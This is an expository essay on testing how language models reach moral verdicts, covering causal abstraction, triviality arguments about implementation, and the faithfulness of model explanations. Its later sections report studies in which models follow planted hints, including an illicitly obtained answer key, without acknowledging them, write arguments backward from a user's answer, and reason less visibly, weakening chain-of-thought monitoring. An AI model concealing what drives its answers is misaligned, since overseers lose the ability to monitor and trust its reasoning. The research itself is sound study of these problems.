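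Copying the harm state from one story into another tests whether the model represents harm separately from consent. A model could instead classify a punch as harmful only when there is no consent, and then classify every harmful act as wrong. Without copying, its verdicts would be the same as those of a model that represents the two separately. To distinguish them, we can copy the harm state from a punch without consent into a story about a tap with consent. If harm and consent are separate variables, the new combination is harm with consent, and the verdict stays "permissible". If the harm state already takes consent into account, the verdict becomes "wrong".

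The stories should express consent in several ways, and the researcher should learn the directions from some acts and test them on others. Directions learned from stories about punches and haircuts should also work for tattoos and surgery. They should work whether the question is "Was this wrong?" or "Was this acceptable?" Copying consent from another story with the same consent status should not change the model's answer.

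A brief search found no study that has run such a test on a moral rule. The framing experiments in Gemma used similar swaps but tested whether the model uses framing information, not whether it follows a particular algorithm.

Behavioural studies offer suitable variables and stories. *MoCa* (2023) lists factors that affect people's moral judgements, such as whether the agent causes the harm personally and whether it would have happened anyway. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) varies whether a harm is a means or a side effect, whether it results from an action or an omission, and whether it was avoidable. GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged acts less permissible when the harm was an avoidable means to an end. A researcher could use these stories to test whether a model implements the principle of double effect from Mikhail's moral grammar,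 by copying the model's internal state for "means" into a story where the harm is a side effect.

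## When many algorithms fit the same network

The test for harm and consent depends on the alignment map, which specifies what part of the network counts as the consent variable. If researchers may choose any map, they can make almost any network pass. Philosophers raised the same problem decades ago, when they argued that even a rock or a wall could count as running a program if any mapping were allowed.

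### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. In 1992 John Searle argued that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, an early word processor. Arguments like these target the simple mapping account of computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) explains that, on this account, a system implements a machine if we can pair its physical states with the machine's states so that the system's changes mirror the machine's.

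Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock in the sun warms from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13. If we pair 10 and 12 with A, and 11 and 13 with B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does. We can do the same for a run of any program, as long as the rock never returns to an earlier state. This worried philosophers because, as Shagrir explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, if the right computation is enough for a mind and every system implements every computation, then a rock has a mind too.

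Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a mapping must also hold for what would have happened had conditions been different. Suppose the machine would stay in B if someone pressed a button. The rock would still warm from 11 degrees to 12, so the mapping would fail. Chalmers also required the machine's states to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. The physical parts must affect one another in the same way as the machine's parts do.

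Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with the weaker claim that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton passes through on one run. This may be enough for an argument about whether a system has a mind at this moment. But anyone who studies a language model wants to know what it would do with other prompts, so they have to consider counterfactuals.

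### Recoding a lookup table

Causal abstraction meets Chalmers's demand for counterfactuals, but its definition doesn't limit how complicated the map can be. Recall the lookup program that judges whether Ann wronged Ben by storing a case number from 1 to 4. Copying that number between cases showed that the program didn't work like its rival, which has separate variables for harm and consent. The lookup program passes the same test if the map recodes the number first:

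| Case | Stored number | Map 1: harm, consent | Map 2: harm, match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap, with consent | 1 | No, yes | No, no |
| Tap, without consent | 2 | No, no | No, yes |
| Punch, with consent | 3 | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| Punch, without consent | 4 | Yes, no | Yes, no |

Suppose we take the punch with consent and copy in the consent value from the tap without consent. Under Map 1, the result is "harm yes, consent no", which the map turns back into the number 4. The program then answers "wrong", as the rule about harm and consent predicts. The program's answer matches the rule's prediction for all 16 possible swaps of consent.

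Map 2 belongs to a different algorithm, which has a "match" variable that is yes if harm and consent are both present or both absent. An act is wrong if there is harm and no match. This algorithm gives the same four verdicts, and the lookup program passes all of this algorithm's swaps too. Copying the match value between the same two stories gives "harm yes, match yes", which the map turns back into 3, so the answer is "permissible". Both algorithms predict their own swaps perfectly because each map defines a different operation on the stored number.

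### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. It has five premises:

1. The possible inputs can go in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, provided the weights are exact real numbers.
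3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these premises, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network if the tests copy only values that real inputs produce and the map can be any reversible function within each layer.

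To prove this, Sutter and colleagues build a map that translates each activation into a new list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the original activation, and therefore the input. The number assigned to consent therefore identifies everything about the story, including whether there was consent. When we copy that number into another story's list, we normally get a combination that no story produces. The map can translate such a combination back into any unused activation, so Sutter and colleagues choose one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. By premise 3, at least one activation leads to that answer, and tiny changes to it leave the answer the same, so an unused one is always available.

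The network contributes very little to this success, because the map has the algorithm's answer to every swap built into it.

Several of the premises are questionable. Few models solve a task perfectly. Some models have tokens that no activation could make the top choice, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so the assumed endless supply of unused activations is an idealisation.

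Premise 2 matters most, because a map can't recover information that a layer has lost. For example, in the hand-built network that compares two pairs of inputs, (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both set the first four hidden units to 0. No map at that layer can make an algorithm fit if its only variable is a copy of the first input. With (0,0,0,0) as the base, copying this variable from (0,0,0,0) should give the answer 1, and copying it from (1,1,0,0) should give 0, but the network gives the same answer both times because the copied activations are identical.

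### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They compared linear maps with non-linear ones, which they built from reversible neural networks. On a version of the task with two pairs, they trained a network with three layers of 16 units. With non-linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately had nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. With linear maps, its accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which might have led a researcher to conclude that the two checks were no longer there. In networks with random weights, the most powerful maps still scored over 80%.

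They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. The 31M and 70M models failed to learn the task even after full training, and scored lower than their untrained versions.

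A third experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. The answer to the task is yes if "(a and b) or (b and c)" is true, which is logically the same as "b and (a or c)". The researchers trained one network to represent the variables of the first formula and another to represent those of the second. With linear maps, the algorithm each network had learned scored almost perfectly, while the other algorithm scored only about 0.75 on one network and 0.65 on the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks, so the test could no longer identify which one a network had learned.

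The search sometimes failed. An algorithm that stores the first input scored about 50% with every kind of map, though Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues say Sutter's team could not learn the necessary maps even with multi-layered reversible networks, and treat this as a sign of how contrived such maps are. This failure seems limited to the algorithm that stores the first input, since the same kind of map succeeded with the others.

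In a more revealing test, Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another. Even the complex maps stopped working on the random 410M model, but on the trained model non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well. Apparently, the maps for the random model depended on the particular names used in training, while those for the trained model captured something the model does with names in general.

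### Several circuits in one small network

The problem also occurs without exotic maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They tested two strategies. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets it, as Wang and colleagues did with the indirect object task. The second starts with an algorithm and searches the activations for its variables, as in the price task. With the first strategy, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and one circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it.

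Even a small network can contain many faithful circuits. Suppose a network takes harm and consent as inputs, each coded 0 or 1, and has three identical neurons that output 1 for harm without consent and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "wrong" if their total is above 0.5. Any circuit that keeps at least one neuron gives the right verdict in every case, so 7 of the 8 possible selections are faithful. Three of those 7 have only one neuron, the smallest number possible. With ten such neurons, 1,023 selections would be faithful.

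A single computation can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron is active only when both of its inputs are active. It computes "and" if "active" means true, but "or" if "active" means false, because then its output is false only when both inputs are false. Researchers can tell which interpretation is right if they know what the inputs and outputs stand for, but deep inside a network they usually don't.

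Some of these alternatives are easy to eliminate. For example, a circuit with only one of the three neurons fails the completeness test. Other alternatives remain after such tests, so researchers need further reasons to prefer one map or algorithm over another.

### Linear maps

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search, which excludes some contrived algorithms. Suppose a network stores harm and consent as two separate numbers, each 0 or 1, and answers "wrong" when harm minus consent is above 0.5. Swapping the consent number always gives the verdict the rule predicts.

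No linear map makes the algorithm with the "match" variable fit this network. Under a linear map, the effect of a swap on "harm minus consent" depends only on the difference between the two stories. If neither story has consent, copying harm from a punch into a tap should leave the verdict at "permissible", so the total can rise from 0 by no more than 0.5. If both have consent, the same swap should change the verdict to "wrong", so the total must rise from −1 by more than 1.5. But the difference between the stories is the same in both cases, so a linear map would change the total by the same amount.

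Linear maps also followed the 410M Pythia model's own progress more closely than non-linear ones. They had near-perfect scores only in the fully trained model, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself, so they may learn part of the task, as non-linear maps can.

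A linear map can miss a real variable or find a false one. It can miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly, as small recurrent networks do when they repeat sequences of symbols. Geiger and colleagues say that no one has yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need more than one direction. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example of a false variable, in which the map uses a direction halfway between the one a network uses for grammatical number and that of a neuron with no causal role. The combination looks like a genuine feature, much as in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, and a rotation is enough to produce it.

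### Simpler maps

Another option is to allow any map but prefer simple ones. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* uses computational complexity to answer the older triviality arguments. The same reasoning applies to the warming rock. Someone has to run WordStar first to know which temperature to pair with which of its states, so the computation happens in making the map rather than in the rock.

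Early in the training of the 410M Pythia model, a map needed eight layers to reach a perfect score. Later in training, one or two layers were enough. Training seems to have made the variable easier to extract. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies an extra layer. Sutter and colleagues point out that research on probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and never resolved it. It would be reasonable to report accuracy for maps of several sizes and to compare each score with the score on a copy of the network with random weights.

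### Predicting answers to new prompts

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion in a minimal sense. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the interventions match, because such a map lets someone control the network. Their example is a system for the task with two pairs that computes whether the first pair is equal and then computes the final answer directly, without checking the second pair separately. We can still recover the missing check, since the second pair is equal exactly when the first check agrees with the answer. But to set the first check to "no" without affecting the second, we would have to change how the system computes both of its variables.

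They argue that not every such description explains much. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, but they want to know how it will handle unfamiliar inputs and how further training will change it. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking each pair, we expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. A description doesn't support such predictions if it relies on states that aren't part of how the system works. On this view, researchers should judge maps partly by how well they predict behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find them.

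Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether this works. They tried to predict which of Llama 3 8B's answers on five tasks were correct after changing the prompts in ways that should not matter. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes the state that carries a variable in the new prompt and copies it into familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the copied state controls the answers as it should under the algorithm, the method predicts that the model also answered the new prompt correctly.

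The researchers compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. In the scores below, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
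| Multiple-choice knowledge, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe's result on prices shows why it is useful to test methods on new prompts. The probe scored 0.96 on the original kind of prompt, higher than counterfactual simulation, but fell to 0.63 when the currency format changed.

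States with higher interchange accuracy generally gave better predictions, but some states in early layers had high interchange accuracy and still predicted poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

This is good evidence that variables found with linear maps can reveal something about unfamiliar prompts. It is weaker evidence that researchers can use prediction to choose between algorithms, because the study took its algorithms from earlier work and did not test rivals against them. The known algorithm for the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra, was also very incomplete. A natural next experiment would give two rival algorithms the same data and compare how well each predicts the model's mistakes.

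### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work the same way without first describing how they work. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can examine every such network, so they create a sample of variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more, and 1 if this happens only half the time.

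To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count duplicates. They built 100 transformers for each algorithm, with different architectures and weights. Pairs of networks that used the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar two different algorithms are.

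Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the indirect object task. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If a 160M model and a 2.8B model share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply the results to the large one.

Models in the same family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The hand-built transformers are better evidence on this point because their architectures varied. The method measures similarity after a linear transformation, so it depends on the assumption that linear maps are the right ones. Some scores also remain unexplained, such as the unexpected similarity between Pythia 160M and GPT-2 Medium.

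### Whether non-uniqueness is a defect

Sometimes several descriptions fit a network because they are all true. In the price task, the algorithm with one check is a less detailed version of the one with two. Other descriptions differ only in their coordinates, like the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows how to carry an abstraction of a network over to a version whose activations are rewritten in new variables without losing information.

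Bishop and Nasuto (2026) go further in *From Maps to Metabolism*, arguing that any computational description depends on how an observer chooses the states, the boundaries of the system and the mapping, and that the physical facts alone don't settle these choices. They are arguing against the idea that computation could be enough for consciousness, for which dependence on an observer would be a serious problem. It is less serious for someone who wants to predict a model's verdicts, because once the researcher has chosen the mapping, the network determines the result of each swap.

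Non-uniqueness becomes a problem when the descriptions predict different results for untested cases. Quine faced the same difficulty with his two grammars. The lookup program fits both the consent rule and the matching rule, but we can't use either rule to predict its output for tattoos, because the program has no entry for them and each map would need a new code for every act we added. If a program does store consent separately, the map that works for punches should work unchanged for tattoos.

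A researcher who runs the consent test on a language model could therefore include the matching rule as a competing algorithm, learn the same kind of map for both, and check which map still works on new acts.

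## The reasons a model gives and the computation behind its answer

A researcher could ask the model why it gave its verdict instead of searching its activations for a consent variable. The model would produce a reply such as "Because Ben hadn't agreed to it" token by token, like the rest of its output, and the reply may or may not describe how the model reached the verdict.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds like a good reason to the reader. It is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithful reasoning by how closely the written steps match the mechanisms the model used. "Faithful" has a different meaning when applied to circuits. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. For example, "I said Yes because the story contained the word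 'desperate'" is a bad justification, but it could accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

Some stated reasons also imply more about the model's computation than others. "Because his daughter was ill" implies only that the model used information about the illness. "I weighed her need against the damage" implies that the model compared two variables, which takes much more evidence to establish.

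### Reasons people give

People's explanations have the same problem. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that when people explain their own behaviour, they often give the reason an outsider would have guessed, whether or not it affected them. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues later asked people about offensive but apparently harmless acts, such as a brother and sister secretly having sex once, using contraception. Many people still condemned the act after the interviewer had answered every reason they gave. Haidt concluded that people usually judge by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. Critics reply that the participants may never have believed the act was harmless, so their first reasons could have been the real ones.

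People describe their own reasons more accurately on some tasks than on others. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of choices between options with several attributes. The importance people said they gave each attribute had a correlation of about 0.80 with the importance their choices implied. Nisbett and Wilson's argument suggests a useful standard for models too, that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

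### Carrying the one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. An attribution graph for the answer instead showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model could combine the two results without carrying.

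The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9. A very different prompt also provides causal evidence for that step. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

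The evidence that the model doesn't carry the 1 is weaker, since a graph can miss a step that falls within its error terms. But there is good reason to expect a mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add through whatever weight adjustments give correct answers. The explanation and the computation therefore need not agree. The same applies to moral verdicts, because human writing contains an enormous number of both verdicts and reasons for them.

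### Reasoning before the answer

A model processes its own earlier text as it continues, so reasoning written before an answer, called a chain of thought, can affect that answer, while an explanation written afterward can't. Researchers can test whether the reasoning mattered by editing it and letting the model carry on from there. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues in which models could still reach the correct answer after the reasoning was cut short or errors were inserted, so in those cases the models didn't need the original text.

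Even when the answer does depend on the written reasoning, the model may be, in Anthropic's words, "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". Lindsey and colleagues traced an example in which the problem involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, which the model can't work out directly, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the attribution graph, it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new one.

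For comparison, the researchers gave the model a problem it could solve, involving the square root of 0.64. It computed the square root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. This is a convincing demonstration for a few prompts, although the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. The graph also can't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

### Planted hints

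Tracing a graph for every answer would take too long, so most tests of faithfulness examine the model's behaviour instead. In the best-known method, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test how often models mention the hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

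In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The overall rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. In the other, Young searched for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

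| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key someone obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

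The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. Suppose a model writes "The professor says B, but let me work it out", and then argues its way to B. A search for the word "professor" counts this as an acknowledgement, while a judge may decide that the reasoning presents B as the model's own conclusion. The measured rate at which models admit to using a hint therefore depends on whether mentioning the hint counts as admitting to using it.

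The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score, and Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. A model would then look unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that hadn't affected its answer. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the result, because the sixth hint, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed just 186 answers.

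Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for words associated with each hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their replies. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for reasons, so a reply may leave out the hint simply because the model followed the prompt. Either way, someone who sees only that reply doesn't learn about the hint.

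Whether a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on what the hint would lead it to do. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints, on standard benchmarks with unmodified questions. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

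*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning* cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that tests like these measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The objection seems right, but it weakens evidence that reasoning is faithful more than evidence that it is unfaithful. When a hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. But even when the reasoning mentions the hint, the rest of it could still be made up.

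### Models that write less down

As models improve, their written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of the computation behind their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning makes it harder to tell what the model is doing than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers had made a similar complaint. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to disclose such changes.

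OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) connects the trend to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Base models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down, and some architecture changes also improve this unwritten reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and notes that Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. If the link holds, ordinary progress in prediction makes written reasoning less necessary.

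A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding its reasons, and OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies. Training may also make reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model for reasoning that carries more information about its output. This worked in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a text can predict an answer perfectly without describing how the model found it, as an argument written backwards from the user's answer would.

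The trend changes little for short moral verdicts. The framing effect in Gemma appeared in the scores for the first token of the answer, before the model had written any reasoning.

### Accurate reports of decision weights

Some self-reports are accurate, and the best evidence comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make, and drew random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between condos that differed in features such as floor space and ceiling height, and always took the one with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices for each character without showing them the weights.

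They then estimated the weights from each model's new choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, so it couldn't work out the weights by looking back at its own choices. The original models, without the fine-tuning, served as the control.

| Correlation with the weights behind the fine-tuned model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
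| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after extra training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The control rules out common sense as an explanation, since an outsider would guess about as well as the original model. The reports are still rough. With a correlation of 0.54, they account for only 29% of the variation in the weights. For the last row, the researchers trained each model to report the weights of half the characters and tested it on the other half.

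The extra training also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. A model could guess some of these preferences from general knowledge, but it already had that knowledge before the extra training. Part of the gain might come from learning how to use the scale.

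Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have created two separate tendencies, one to choose low ceilings and another to say that low ceilings matter. Researchers could use Evans's idea of a common cause to test this. If one internal state produces both the choice and the report, changing that state should change both.

### Detecting an injected concept

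Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can detect its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tell a model that they may inject a "thought" into its activations, then ask whether it detects one. On some trials they add a concept's direction to the activations, as in steering, and on control trials they add nothing. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most successful models, reported the injection and correctly named the concept, such as text in capital letters, on only about a fifth of trials.

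Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it must have used something in its activations. A steered model that keeps writing about bread could instead notice this in its own text and infer that someone had tampered with it. The rest of Claude Opus 4.1's description deserves less trust. It called the injected thought "overly intense", which may be an embellishment that the prompt encouraged, according to the paper.

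*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model in the prompt that half of the trials are controls, and scores detection and identification separately. The controls are needed because a model that says Yes on 40% of injection trials and 38% of control trials has detected almost nothing. Detection also needs its own score, since adding a direction for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has detected the injection, so naming the concept proves little by itself. Strong steering might also push a model towards Yes in general, so a careful test would inject concepts while asking questions whose answer is obviously No.

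Noticing an artificial disturbance is also very different from knowing why one reached a verdict. These experiments make it more credible that a model can sometimes report on its own states, but we can't tell from them which of its everyday explanations are such reports.

### Checking a moral justification

Suppose a model answers Yes to the "desperate father" version of the pharmacy story and No to the "thief" version. It explains the Yes by saying that the daughter's need for medicine outweighed the theft. The "thief" version also mentions the daughter and the medicine, so that reason can't by itself explain why the verdicts differ. Pairs like this can therefore serve as hint experiments, with the tone as the hint. A researcher would take the stories where the tone changed the verdict and count how often the model's explanation mentions it.

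None of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed checked whether a model's moral justification was the real basis for its verdict. Without that check, a justification is good evidence that the model can connect a consideration with a verdict, but weak evidence that the consideration produced the verdict. Justifications are still an easy source of hypotheses about what produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate descriptions of a model's activations, which sometimes reveal a suspicion of being tested that doesn't appear in the model's output. These descriptions could suggest hypotheses that the justification leaves out.

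To test the stated reason, a researcher could find the state that represents the daughter's illness and replace it with the state from a story in which she has already recovered. If the logit gap falls, the model uses the illness, and the justification is correct but possibly incomplete. The researcher could then replace the state that represents the framing. If that also changes the gap, the justification is incomplete. If only the framing swap changes the gap, the justification is a rationalisation. Confirming that the model "weighed" need against damage would take the full set of swaps from the harm and consent test, with need and damage as separate variables.

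When the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the researcher can also edit that reasoning, for example by changing "she is still ill" to "she has recovered", and see whether the verdict changes. If it stays the same, it didn't depend on that sentence.

Another experiment would test where the explanation comes from. The researcher replaces the illness state only while the model produces its verdict, then removes the intervention and asks for reasons. If the verdict changes to No, a model with access to its earlier computation might explain that the daughter no longer needed the medicine. A model that composes its reasons afterwards would instead reread the story, which still has a sick child and a theft, and give a plausible argument for No.
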